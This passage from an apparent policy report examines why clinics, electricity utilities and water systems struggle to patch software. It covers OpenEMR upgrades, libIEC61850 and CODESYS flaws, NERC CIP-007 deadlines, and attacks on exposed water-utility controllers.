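A practice with three doctors might keep OpenEMR on its own server and pay a technician by the hour. Before an upgrade, the technician has to back up the database and stored documents, and should check that the backups can be restored. They then need to try the new version on a spare machine to see whether the practice's own forms and add-on modules still work. The upgrade might take an evening, when nobody needs the records. If something goes wrong, the practice either sees patients without their histories the next morning or goes back to the old version, which still has the security flaws.

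Making a backup can also be an obstacle. OpenEMR has a built-in page for downloading a copy of the data, meant for operators without direct access to their server. At the August meeting the maintainers considered removing the page because people kept finding new flaws in it after several fixes. They recommended standard backup tools instead, which a clinic can use only if it has someone who knows how.

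Local changes can make upgrading far more expensive. Many clinics have paid a programmer to adapt OpenEMR to their work, and a new version may overwrite or break those changes. The maintainers estimated that removing or updating the changes in a heavily modified copy of version 7 could cost tens of thousands of dollars. They also expected upgrading to be hard for clinics still running version 6 on XAMPP, a bundle of server software.

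New releases sometimes introduce faults. Some modules stopped working between versions 8.0 and 8.1, so clinics that depended on them could not upgrade. In August, a user on the OpenEMR forum reported errors in the group therapy pages of versions 8.2 and 8.3. A clinic that runs therapy groups might reasonably have waited for a later version, going without the August security fixes in the meantime.

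Clinics also have to upgrade often. OpenEMR (2026) released version 8.2.0 on 8 July, and 8.5.0 was the fourth version in 110 days. The maintainers would like to release new versions weekly and publish fixes for critical flaws within about a day. This would help organisations that can install each release, and smaller changes might be easier to test, but a practice that pays for one upgrade a year would be no safer.

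The clinic is also responsible for the software OpenEMR runs on. On 21 October, five days before version 8.5.0 came out, an alert went up on the forum about emergency patches for two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language most of OpenEMR is written in. By the next day the project had fixed its Docker images, ready-made packages containing OpenEMR and the software it needs. Clinics using these images could replace the whole package, while others had to update PHP themselves. A clinic can also pay a company to host the system and do this work.

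Even a well-organised user can struggle to update quickly. An Irish programme for homeless people and refugees has 25,000 patients and 58 providers on OpenEMR. Its contract requires it to update within seven days after a critical or severe vulnerability becomes public. In July it was still using version 8.0, and it had to update several modules before it could move to 8.2. The programme wanted the maintainers to delay the first wave of security releases by two or three weeks because of other deadlines, while the researchers in the queue were pressing the maintainers to publish.

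The maintainers have proposed tools to make upgrading easier. One would warn administrators, but not doctors or nurses, when they log in to an out-of-date system. Another, which OpenEMR (2026) discussed on 25 August, would automate backups and upgrades for clinics that do not use Docker. These tools could save a technician several hours, though a clinic that has modified the software would still have to test its changes.

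AI could also make it cheaper to adapt a clinic's old modifications to a new version. The work is mostly programming, and an AI agent might do in an afternoon what now costs thousands of dollars, provided someone at the clinic can check the result. In the summer of 2026, Neil Kimber, a member of the OpenEMR community, used AI to rebuild the system with newer software in about nine days. He reported that his version had about 95% of the original's features. The maintainers were more interested in whether a clinic could move its existing database into the new system, which they considered the hard part.

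## Electricity: a flaw in the libIEC61850 substation library

Electricity substations work day and night, so they have no closing hours for upgrades, as a clinic does for its records system. Utilities also depend on equipment makers for most of their fixes, as hospitals do for scanners. In May 2026 the maintainer of libIEC61850, an open-source library for substation equipment, fixed four flaws within a day of hearing about them. A release containing the fixes came out 76 days later, and only then could equipment makers start building and testing updates on a supported version.

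### What the computers in a substation do

A substation connects power lines and changes the voltage between them. Its most important computers are protective relays, which monitor the current and voltage on a line or transformer. If a tree falls on a line, the current surges and the relay trips a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, usually within a fraction of a second. If the relay failed to act, the surge could destroy equipment, injure people or black out a much larger area. Other computers send measurements to a control centre and carry out its commands, such as opening a breaker so that a crew can work safely.

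In newer substations, these devices communicate over a network using an international standard called IEC 61850. According to the security company Claroty, the standard's MMS messages carry readings and commands between the devices and the control system, and its GOOSE messages pass directly from one device to another. The German company MZ Automation maintains the libIEC61850 library, which handles both types.

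A relay can't protect its line while it restarts. If the line has a second relay, the utility may be able to rely on that one for a few minutes. Otherwise it has to switch the line off, and the neighbouring lines must carry the extra power. The control room first checks that those lines could carry it even if one of them failed, which they may not be able to do on a hot afternoon when demand is high. Utilities therefore plan such outages well ahead, often for mild months, and may cancel them at short notice if a storm comes. Control-centre servers are usually easier to patch, since many utilities run them in pairs and can update one while the other works.

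### Four flaws and a 76-day wait

Abhinav Agarwal, the engineer who found the DCMTK flaws, also found these four with AI help in less than a week. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) had described the method a month earlier. Some AI agents argue that a suspected flaw is real, while others try to disprove it. A model from a different family checks the flaws that remain, and a person reviews the final findings. In earlier work on seven targets, the agents rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. But ten reviewing agents once unanimously endorsed a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that did not exist, and only a practical test exposed the error.

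The table follows Agarwal's (2026) disclosure of four flaws in *libIEC61850*. In the configurations Agarwal tested, an attacker needed no password to exploit any of them.

| Flaw | Severity | What the attacker sends | What else the attack needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-49035 | 8.1 | A connection request with a very small message size, then a request to read a file | A large file on the device, or a way to upload one |
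| CVE-2026-50039 | 7.5 | A request to read a value | An item on the device with an identifier longer than 64 bytes |
| CVE-2026-50032 | 7.5 | A request to write to a list of values, with no data in it | An existing list, and no access control |
| CVE-2026-50103 | 6.5 | One malformed GOOSE message | Access to the substation's local network |

All four can crash the program that uses the library. The first can do more, because of a subtraction error. When a program connects to the device, it sends the size in bytes of the largest message it will accept. The library subtracted 20 from that number and used the result as the limit on how much of a file it sent at once. It did not check for numbers below 20, and the variable that held the result could not be negative. If an attacker set the maximum message size to 10 bytes, the limit became 4,294,967,286 instead of minus 10. The library then copied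 an entire file into a 65,100-byte space and overwrote the memory beyond it.

In a laboratory, Agarwal used this flaw to run commands on the machine after switching off the standard protections that make memory addresses hard to predict. With those protections on, an attacker would need a second flaw that reveals the addresses, so a well-configured device is more likely to crash than to run the attacker's commands. Some embedded devices lack these protections.

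Agarwal reported the flaws on 7 May, and the next day MZ Automation fixed all four in its public development code. On 3 July Agarwal told the company and CISA of plans to publish attack code once the advisory was out. On 23 July the company released version 1.6.2, CISA (2026) issued advisory ICSA-26-204-06, and Agarwal published the attack code. Utilities received their first official warning on the same day that a program to crash the library became available for anyone to download.

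Equipment makers can also use the attack code to check that their updates work. Skilled attackers had already had 76 days to study the fixes, so publishing the code mostly helped less skilled attackers. MITRE's *Stack-based Buffer Overflow in MZ Automation libIEC61850* (2026), the public record of the worst flaw, listed no known attacks as of 24 July.

Nobody has publicly explained the long wait for the release. MZ Automation may have spent some of it collecting other fixes, since version 1.6.2 contained several that had no CVE numbers. Lutra Security's *MZ Automation libiec61850 Out-of-bounds Read* (2026) lists another GOOSE flaw that became public on 30 July but was already absent from 1.6.2. Combining fixes saves manufacturers from testing each one separately, but it leaves the first flaws exposed for longer.

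The project doesn't always respond within a day. On 8 August, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19259* (2026) listed a less serious flaw in versions up to 1.6.1. Attack code was already public, and the maintainers had not replied. The project also doesn't always have a release ready when an advisory is published. In 2022, CISA's *MZ Automation libIEC61850* identified the corrected version 1.5 by a 40-character code for a single change.

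### From the library to the relay

A manufacturer has to build version 1.6.2 into its own firmware, the software that runs a device. Engineers then run conformance tests, which check that the device still exchanges messages correctly with other companies' equipment. They also have to test that a relay disconnects a faulty line in time and doesn't disconnect a healthy one. A relay that sends correct messages can still fail these tests, for example if the new code delays its response.

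Neither Agarwal's disclosure nor the CVE record lists any products that contain libIEC61850, so people outside the manufacturers can't easily tell when these fixes reach products. Hitachi Energy's RTU500, a controller that links substation equipment to a control centre, gives some idea of how long that can take. Its firmware contains other open-source libraries, including libexpat, which reads structured text files.

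CISA's September 2025 advisory, *Hitachi Energy RTU500 Series*, covered library flaws with CVE numbers from 2023, 2024 and 2025. Coyle (2026) described another set in *Public ICS Disclosures* in February 2026, and Tenable's *Hitachi Energy RTU500 NULL Pointer Dereference (CVE-2026-24515)* covers one from June.

| Advisory | Library | Year in the CVE number | Corrected firmware at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
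| September 2025 | openLDAP | 2023 | Ready for three of four affected branches |
| September 2025 | libexpat (four flaws) | 2024 | Ready |
| February 2026 | libexpat (two flaws) | 2024 and 2025 | Ready for three of five affected versions |
| June 2026 | libexpat | 2026 | Listed for three branches |

The September 2025 advisory came at least 20 months after the openLDAP flaw was numbered. Owners of the oldest branch had to wait longer because their fix, version 12.7.8, was not yet out, and CISA told them to install it "when available". Tenable listed that version among the fixes by June 2026. The libexpat flaw from 2026 took no more than about five months.

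These gaps are only a rough measure of how long the manufacturer's work took, because the advisories don't show when Hitachi Energy learned of each flaw or started on the firmware. The company also had little reason to hurry, since the flaws in the September advisory could make the controller restart or lose a connection, and most required the attacker to log in first.

The utility then runs its own tests on the firmware, because its settings differ from the manufacturer's. A technician might load the settings from a real substation onto a spare relay, feed it simulated faults and check which breakers it would open. After that, the utility has to schedule an outage. It may also have to send someone to the site, because it has blocked remote updates for security or because a failed update could leave the relay unable to start.

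No one seems to have published measurements of how long utilities spend bench-testing updates, waiting for outages or visiting sites. Agarwal names similar steps but gives no times. The delays could add up, though. If a utility has the same relay in 20 substations and can arrange an outage at one of them each week, the last substation gets the update 19 weeks after the first, even if every installation goes well.

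### What CIP-007 requires

Large parts of the North American grid have had mandatory rules on patching for years. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States, and six regional bodies help enforce them. Requirement R2 of NERC's *CIP-007-6* sets out what a utility must do about security patches. The table's last column applies its deadlines to a patch published by a utility's source on 23 July 2026, assuming the utility had finished its previous assessment earlier that day.

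| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which sources of patches to follow for each device | Done in advance | |
| Assess whether new patches apply to the utility's equipment | At least once every 35 days | 27 August |
| Install each applicable patch, or write or revise a dated mitigation plan | 35 days after finishing the assessment | 1 October |
| Carry out the plan | Whatever the plan says | No fixed limit |

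The two periods add up to as much as 70 days, and a utility can comply without having installed anything by then. In a mitigation plan, the utility sets out what it will do about the flaw and by when. The measures can include compensating controls, such as blocking access to the device. NERC's guidance allows the deadline to be an event, such as "at next scheduled outage of at least two days duration". The utility's own senior manager for CIP, or a delegate, can approve an extension. If the plan lists only protections the utility already has, it counts as complete once it is written.

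NERC deliberately leaves the timing open. The guidance describes R2 as a requirement to know about vulnerabilities and manage them, not strictly to install every patch. It warns that a patch can make a system less reliable and utilities may have to refuse changes during high demand or threatening weather.

The deadlines also leave out much of the delay before a patch reaches the utility. A utility may track patches from the equipment maker instead of the library's maintainer, because the maker has to approve a patch before the utility can safely use it. The first 35-day period then applies only once the maker publishes its update, so neither the 76-day wait for libIEC61850 nor the months the maker might need afterwards would count towards a CIP-007 deadline.

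Another criticism, published on the industry website Energy Central, is that R2 treats every patch alike. A utility must install the patch or address the flaw some other way even if the flaw poses almost no danger, which takes time away from urgent work. The guidance eases this somewhat by letting a plan rely on existing protections, but someone still has to assess every patch and write the plan. If AI leads to many more patches, this paperwork will grow even if few of them matter to the grid.

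Utilities will follow the present rules for some time. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised standards in March, mainly to accommodate virtualisation, which lets several systems share one physical computer. The revised standards take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

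### Which equipment the rule leaves out

With a few exceptions, CIP-007 covers only the bulk electric system, which generally means equipment at 100 kilovolts or more, and not the local networks that deliver power to homes. The exceptions include local companies with large systems that automatically cut off customers to save the rest of the grid. Within the bulk system, the standard applies to devices whose failure or misuse would affect reliable operation within 15 minutes, and to some connected equipment such as firewalls.

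Utilities then rate these systems as high, medium or low impact, and R2 applies only to the first two. A small utility with only low-impact systems is exempt from CIP-007, though a separate standard, CIP-003, sets some security rules for it. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) approves a stronger version of CIP-003. CIP-007 also excludes nuclear plant systems covered by nuclear regulators' security rules, and network links between separate protected sites.

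The patching deadlines still do not apply to some equipment in the covered group. A utility does not have to name a source of patches for a device whose software nobody can update, or whose maker has gone out of business.

The ratings depend on the utility's own calculations. A control centre that runs power plants with a combined output of at least 1,500 megawatts must be rated at least medium impact. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) reports that some companies had not counted small sources on local networks, such as solar panels and batteries, towards the total. One operator had more than 500 such sources, with a combined capacity above 1,700 megavolt-amperes. A company that leaves them out could rate its control centre as low impact and never apply R2 there.

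### How well utilities comply

Compliance looks fairly good in the federal audits. FERC's staff audited several companies in fiscal year 2025 and found that most of their security processes met the mandatory requirements. None of the three main lessons in the audit report concerned CIP-007.

Utilities' reports of their own violations look worse. The *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) from WECC, the regional body for the western grid, found that self-reported violations of CIP standards had risen 50% in four years, with a notable rise under R2, which covers patch management. Across North America, five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). The most-reported standard for grid operations and planning had 89.

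WECC notes that the number of self-reports partly depends on how well companies spot their own mistakes and on problems that affect several related companies at once, so more reports do not necessarily mean worse patching. Many violations may be missed dates or missing records. Kerrick Rosemond, an analyst at the Texas regional body, seems to have these in mind in *Security Patch Management*, which recommends automatic reminders and tools that record when staff assessed and installed each patch.

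Violation counts also can't show how long equipment stays vulnerable. A utility breaks the rule if it installs a patch on day 80 without a plan, but not if it leaves the device unpatched for two years under an approved plan. Regulators could show these delays more clearly by publishing how many mitigation plans are open, how old they are and how often managers extend them.

### One CODESYS flaw in 26 products

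The wait for a fix can differ even among products from a single supplier, as it did with a flaw announced at the end of November 2026. CODESYS Control is software that runs industrial controllers, the small computers that operate machinery in factories and power plants. ThreatRoundup's *PLC2Shell* (2026) reports that it is in more than 10 million devices from over 500 manufacturers. Many of them sell it under their own brand, so a customer may own it without recognising the name CODESYS.

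Limes Security's *PLC2Shell* (2026) describes about 40 vulnerabilities in CODESYS products, 11 of which have CVE numbers. The worst, CVE-2026-127148, has a severity score of 9.8. An attacker who can reach the interface engineers use to program a controller can run code on the controller without a password. The researchers showed this in a laboratory on several operating systems and on a Schneider Electric controller.

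The flaw affects 26 products, according to The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026).

| Products | Examples | Position on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Windows-based controllers, the toolkit for device makers, a safety runtime, engineers' programming software | Fixed in version 3.5.22.50 |
| 13 | Linux-based controllers, WAGO touch panels, Raspberry Pi | Waiting for version 4.24.0.0, planned for December |

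The researchers sent their findings to CODESYS in July, at least four months before the announcement, but the company still had fixes for only half of the products when the flaw was announced. Owners of the other 13 learned about the flaw before they could install a fix. Attackers might study a fixed product to learn how to attack an unfixed one, although this is harder with compiled programs than with open-source code. Limes Security is withholding the details of its attack until the patches are widely installed, whereas Agarwal published attack code on the day of the release. The Hacker News reported no known attacks.

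After the toolkit is fixed, other manufacturers still have to issue their own updates. The same flaw may therefore remain in one brand of controller for years after it has been fixed in another.

The safety runtime needs special care because safety controllers shut down a machine before it can hurt someone. Manufacturers have these controllers certified. If they change one, they have to show that it still shuts the machine down reliably, and the certifier may need to examine the change. Nobody has shown that the CODESYS flaw could defeat a certified safety function in use, so a factory might reasonably restrict access to the programming interface first and wait for a properly tested update.

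Some suppliers have stopped passing on fixes for other companies' software. Festo, which makes automation equipment, used to bundle the CODESYS programming software with its own suite. In an advisory that CERT@VDE (2026) published in February, Festo said the suite now contained only a connector and told customers to keep CODESYS up to date themselves. Customers no longer have to wait for Festo to repackage each fix, but they have to follow a second company's security notices.

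### When leaving a controller alone is safer

Many engineers prefer, with good reason, not to change a relay that has worked correctly for ten years. A relay rarely has to respond to a fault, so if an update breaks the code that does this, nobody may notice until lightning strikes the line months later and the breaker stays closed. An update could also make the relay disconnect a healthy line and cut off customers' power.

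The danger from the flaw may be small because an attacker has to reach the relay, which often sits on an isolated network behind a locked fence. The libIEC61850 GOOSE flaw requires access to the local network, and someone who already has that access may have easier ways to cause harm. The utility can also reduce the risk without changing the relay's software. Agarwal recommends limiting which machines can send MMS messages, turning off unneeded file services and blocking untrusted GOOSE messages at the edge of the network. Turning off the file service would protect against the worst of the four flaws and any others that researchers later find in that service.

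So waiting makes sense when the risk from an attack before the next planned outage is lower than the risk from updating now. That comparison can change quickly. A new remote-access connection for a contractor might let an attacker reach the relay, and public attack code makes an attempt more likely. The type of flaw matters too, since one that lets attackers run their own commands is worse than one that only causes a restart. A utility also cannot use the workaround of blocking all MMS messages if its control centre uses them to operate the substation.

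The number of identical devices also matters. Suppose a utility has 500 relays of one model and one update in 250 goes wrong. It would expect two faulty relays. If it updates a few substations at a time, the failures would probably be months apart, and it could stop updating after the first. But an attacker inside the network could crash dozens of relays on the same afternoon. Operators plan for the sudden loss of a line or a transformer, but they can't plan for every combination of simultaneous failures.

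AI is also making it less safe to assume that few attackers will study obscure industrial software. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reported that the security company Forescout had used AI to find 99 flaws in embedded network software in 90 hours. Forescout estimated that the work would otherwise have taken nine months. According to Agarwal, Google found in May 2026 that state-linked attackers were asking AI models to look for flaws in device firmware and communication protocols that they could exploit without logging in.

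A decision to leave a relay unpatched therefore needs a review date and a list of events that would reopen it, such as a new network connection or the first reported attack. The utility can also test the update while it waits. If a storm or a repair takes the line out of service early, the crew can then install the update without a separate outage.

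## Water utilities: few staff and exposed controllers

Water utilities run their pumps, valves and chemical feeds with industrial controllers much like those in power plants. But most water utilities are far smaller than an electricity company, and no federal rule like CIP-007 requires them to assess security patches. Since 2023, attackers have repeatedly taken over water utilities' controllers, mostly without exploiting a software flaw.

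### Some 40,000 very small utilities

The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, which supply the same homes all year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). Together they serve more than 324 million people. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classes 81% of the systems as small, meaning they serve 3,300 people or fewer. These roughly 40,000 systems supply only 7% of customers, or about 570 people each on average. Fewer than 10% of systems serve 10,000 people or more, but they supply 84% of customers.

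There seems to be no national count of how many water systems employ anyone for computer security. Wright testified to the House science committee that smaller systems often have no dedicated security staff. Tisdale told the committee that in most rural systems the operator who runs the treatment plant also reads the meters and answers the phone, sometimes with a part-time helper (*Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale*, 2026). Fifty-seven percent of these operators plan to retire within ten years.

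In a 2026 industry survey reported by Smart Cities Dive, nearly a quarter of small systems said they had little or no ability to put security practices in place. Many utilities also don't know exactly what equipment they have, and staff can't patch or disconnect a controller they don't know about. The Water Sector Coordinating Council's *Water and Wastewater Systems Cybersecurity 2021 State of the Sector* (2021) reports 606 responses to a voluntary survey. Only 31% of utilities had identified every networked device in their control systems, according to *Cybersecurity* (2021), a summary from WaterISAC, the sector's centre for sharing threat information.

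As a result, old flaws go unfixed. NJCCIC, New Jersey's state cybersecurity centre, cites a CISA finding that one in ten water and wastewater plants had recently identified a critical vulnerability. More than 80% of those vulnerabilities involved software flaws discovered before 2017. Makers had probably published fixes for most of them years earlier, so writing fixes faster would have made little difference.

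Large utilities have security problems too. In 2024 the EPA's inspector general assessed 1,062 water systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities in 97.

### Attacks on controllers, 2023 to 2026

On 25 November 2023, attackers calling themselves Cyber Av3ngers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water line in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*. Workers had to stop pumping at one station and run the system by hand. The FBI (2023) describes Cyber Av3ngers as a persona affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

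The controller, made by the Israeli company Unitronics, still had its default password. According to the security company Securonix, changing the password would have kept the attackers out. The same campaign compromised at least 75 Unitronics devices in water and other sectors. On some of them the attackers replaced the control program with their own, and in July 2026 US agencies said they were still finding that code.

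The default password has its own CVE number, CVE-2023-6448 (Cyber Advisors, 2026), so a scanner may list it alongside ordinary software flaws. Unitronics responded with a new version of its programming software that makes users change the password, but a utility with nobody to change a password is unlikely to have anyone to install the new version.

By March 2026 an Iran-affiliated group was disrupting a wider range of controllers. FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory published in April and updated on 22 July, names models from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens. The attackers installed the manufacturers' programming software on rented servers and used it to connect to misconfigured controllers over the internet, much as an engineer would. They copied the control programs,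 altered them and falsified the readings on operators' screens. Some changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone noticing.

Tenable's *What to Know About CyberAv3ngers* adds that the group exploited CVE-2021-22681, a flaw that lets an attacker bypass the login check on some Rockwell controllers. Rockwell has issued no patch, so owners can only protect the controllers by other means. This is the only case in the series where a new patch might have helped. But the flaw received its CVE number five years earlier, which suggests that the obstacle to a patch is harder to overcome than a shortage of programmers' time.

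The most disruptive attacks came a few days after the July update. On 26 and 27 July, attackers interfered with control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to LevelBlue's *Review of the July 2026 Cyberattacks Against U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2026). Michigan soon found nine more affected systems. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) cites reports from at least seven states.

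That warning covered attacks on two older Rockwell controllers, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses, then turned on password protection and set their own passwords, which locked the operators out. At least some owners had evidently left the protection off. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reported that many of the controllers were connected directly to cellular modems with no firewall. LevelBlue found no sign that the attackers had relied on a specific software flaw.

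In Braham, Minnesota, the attack disabled the controls of the well and treatment plant, and the town temporarily relied on the water already in its tower. Other utilities lost pressure or had flooding. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, and some utilities told customers to boil their water, according to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026).

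Many towns avoided worse harm by running their equipment by hand, but not every utility can do this. SANS's *Group Purchasing* cites a survey in which 39% of water facilities could not operate manually during an attack or were unsure whether they could.

Officials tentatively linked the July attacks to Iran, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. But as of 3 August, no US agency had formally blamed a country or group. The methods resembled those of the Iranian campaign, but the controllers were different models, and LevelBlue warned that pro-Russian groups also look for exposed water equipment.

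*The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the Iranian group's work in more detail. The Hacker News, which covered the findings, dates the activity from February 2025 to August 2026. Most of it is probably the campaign described in the federal advisory, because the FBI's list of the attackers' addresses includes a Swiss server that is also described in ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). Every month from March to June 2026, that server gained tools for another type of industrial equipment. According to ThreatRoundup, the group attacked controllers that anyone on the internet could reach and never used a zero-day, a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about.

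### What a patch could have prevented

| Attack | Way in | Would a new patch have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aliquippa and other Unitronics sites, from November 2023 | Default password | Only one that forced owners to choose a new password |
| Iranian campaign, in the advisory of April and July 2026 | Exposed, misconfigured controllers; also an unpatched Rockwell flaw, according to Tenable | Possibly for the Rockwell flaw, if Rockwell could make one |
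| Attacks in at least seven states, July 2026 (no official attribution) | Exposed controllers, some with password protection off | No |
| Iranian campaign as Unit 42 described it, November 2026 | Exposed controllers | No |

Faster patch-writing would have done little against these attacks. If a controller accepts commands from anyone who can reach it, an attacker can stop the pump even if the software has no bugs. Utilities can fix this by taking the controller off the public internet or putting it behind a gateway that requires a password and a second proof of identity. The FBI and EPA also advise setting the switch on the controller to "run", which blocks changes to the program until someone turns the switch back.

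Utilities connected these controllers so that operators could reach them remotely. A small system may have wells, tanks and pumping stations spread over many miles, and remote access lets one operator check them all without driving to each. If the operator unplugs the modem, someone has to make the trip. A secure gateway keeps remote access, but the utility has to buy it and find someone to set it up.

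Often that person is a contractor. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar networks, installed by outside companies, so an attacker who had learned how to get into one could get into others. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) summarises a CISA alert that said the victims included utilities with mature security programmes, which the similar networks may also explain. Similar networks could also make repairs easier, since a contractor who finds the mistake at one town can correct it for every customer with the same design.

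A utility that puts its controllers behind a gateway still has to patch the gateway, because it is exposed to the internet and attackers often exploit flaws in such equipment. But the utility then has one modern device to update rather than dozens of old controllers, some of which no longer get updates.

AI might help these utilities more by finding and securing exposed equipment than by writing patches. It could read a list of a town's network connections, identify a pumping station that has no firewall and draft instructions for the contractor. If somebody has the time, a utility can already do much of this without AI by using the guide to finding exposed equipment that CISA published in August. Tisdale asked Congress to fund AI tools designed for a utility with one operator and a part-time helper. Such tools would have to leave the operator very little to do.

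### Booba: two security firms on one network

In November 2026, ransomware called Booba got into a water treatment plant on the US East Coast and spread to the local government that runs the plant. ThreatDown's *Ransomware hit a US water plant, then spread to the local government* (2026) describes the incident from the government's side, where ThreatDown was monitoring the computers for signs of attack.

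A different company looked after the plant. The attackers launched the ransomware from a machine on the plant's side without ThreatDown's software, according to ThreatRoundup's *Booba Ransomware Jumped From a Water Plant to Town Hall* (2026). ThreatDown's staff saw two or three alerts in quick succession and a computer with nearly every file renamed. They cut 40 workstations and eight servers off from the network at once. Three of the 48 were already encrypted. The plant's provider took every computer there offline, and ThreatDown found no sign that the water supply was affected.

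ThreatDown didn't learn that another company was responsible for the plant until it phoned the customer during the attack. The two networks were connected, so ransomware could cross between them, but neither provider monitored both. An attacker could prepare on one network without the other network's provider seeing anything. ThreatDown sells monitoring, so it has an interest in this lesson, but the town had options that didn't require buying more monitoring. It could have given each provider the other's phone number and a map of the connections, or put a firewall between the plant and the town hall.

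A patch may not have helped here either. The Booba group usually gets in with stolen passwords or through remote-desktop services left open to the internet, according to ThreatRoundup's *Booba Project Ransomware Claims 102 Victims, Mostly Small-Town America* (2026). That doesn't establish how it entered this plant. Most of the victims it claims are small American organisations, with health care practices the largest group and local governments the second largest.

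### The federal rule that lasted seven months

States inspect water systems about every three years in a "sanitary survey", which covers the wells, the treatment equipment and how staff run them. In March 2023 the EPA tried to use these surveys to improve security at water systems. It issued a memorandum telling states to assess the security of the control equipment during the same visit, and called this an interpretation of existing law rather than a new rule.

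Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court, and two trade groups, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association, joined the case on their side. The court put the memorandum on hold in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, the month before the attack on Aliquippa.

The challengers argued that the EPA had skipped the rulemaking procedure, in which an agency normally publishes a proposal and considers objections, and had expanded the inspections beyond what Congress allowed. The second argument has since gained some support. Hinchman (2026) reports in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency), that the EPA later reviewed its own powers. The EPA found that nobody was required to assess cyber risks at wastewater plants and some drinking-water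 systems, and that the law gave it little authority to change this.

There were practical objections too. An inspector who knows about wells and chlorine may know little about firewalls. If states collect reports on every utility's weaknesses, an attacker who steals them has a list of targets. Small systems also have few customers to share the cost. If a security assessment and the repairs that follow cost $20,000, that comes to about $35 per person in a town of 570, compared with 20 cents in a city of 100,000. The town may also need the money to remove lead or other contaminants, which the law does require.

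Even so, basic inspections would have covered the right weaknesses. An inspector doesn't need much expertise to ask whether a controller is reachable from the internet and whether anyone has changed its password. On a three-year cycle, inspectors would have visited most systems by the spring of 2026, before the July attacks. But some operators would not have known the answers, and inspections would not have provided the money for a gateway.

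The law still requires only systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computers, and prepare an emergency plan. These systems must review both every five years and certify to the EPA that they have done so. For the other 81% of systems, this is voluntary. Compliance is poor even where the duty applies. In 2024 the EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements.

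Congress was considering several bills in 2026. One, S. 4949, would fund security training and grants. Another proposal would create an independent body to write security standards for water systems under EPA supervision, much as NERC does for the grid under FERC. Several water associations support this proposal, so they do not object to regulation itself. In August, AWWA (2026) called for national minimum requirements that water professionals would help write.

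The Congressional Research Service notes that an attack on the transmission grid could affect several states, whereas an attack on a water system would usually harm only one community because water systems are mostly separate. That weakens the case for holding a village to the same standard as a large city. Standards for water might therefore exempt the smallest systems, as CIP-007 does for electricity, and so change nothing for most utilities.

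Federal help may shrink. For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested 65% less for the CISA programme that gives infrastructure owners technical help, and cut its request for security assessments to about 58% of the 2026 level. Congress has never set aside money for the security assistance to water systems that it authorised in 2018.

### What volunteers can do

DEF CON Franklin, the best-known attempt to fill the gap, sends volunteer security experts to small utilities. The DEF CON hacker conference, the University of Chicago and the National Rural Water Association started it in late 2024, and it has since added about one utility a month. By August 2026 it had sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states and was still working with six of them, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

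Finding volunteers was easier than finding water utilities that trusted an outsider and had time for one. The Record's *DEF CON volunteers step up to help water sector* reports that organiser Jake Braun had to close the sign-up page after 350 people responded. The rural water association was able to recruit the first seven utilities because their operators already knew it.

The volunteers change default passwords and turn on multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. They also help staff map their networks and write down what to do in an attack, which almost none of the utilities had done. Attackers used these kinds of weakness in Aliquippa and Minnesota. Some utilities get a few calls and others a visit, and most can phone with questions afterwards, but there is no public total of the hours this takes. No one has published a before-and-after comparison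 either, so the evidence that the help works is mainly what the participants say.

Chelsie Johnson runs public works in Wilder, Idaho, which supplies water to 1,500 people and has two or three staff to run the whole city. After a handful of meetings with a volunteer, she made a series of security improvements, then showed officials from neighbouring towns how to set up multifactor authentication. Other utilities dropped out of the volunteer programme when lead pipes or chemical contamination took up their time.

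Free security products often came with other costs that water utilities could not afford. Franklin reviewed what security companies offered utilities for free and found most of it useless to them. One company's free licences worked only with an expensive device, and another's free monitoring required a paid consultant to interpret the results. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, based on a separate training project, also concluded that being free is not enough and that utilities need hands-on technical help.

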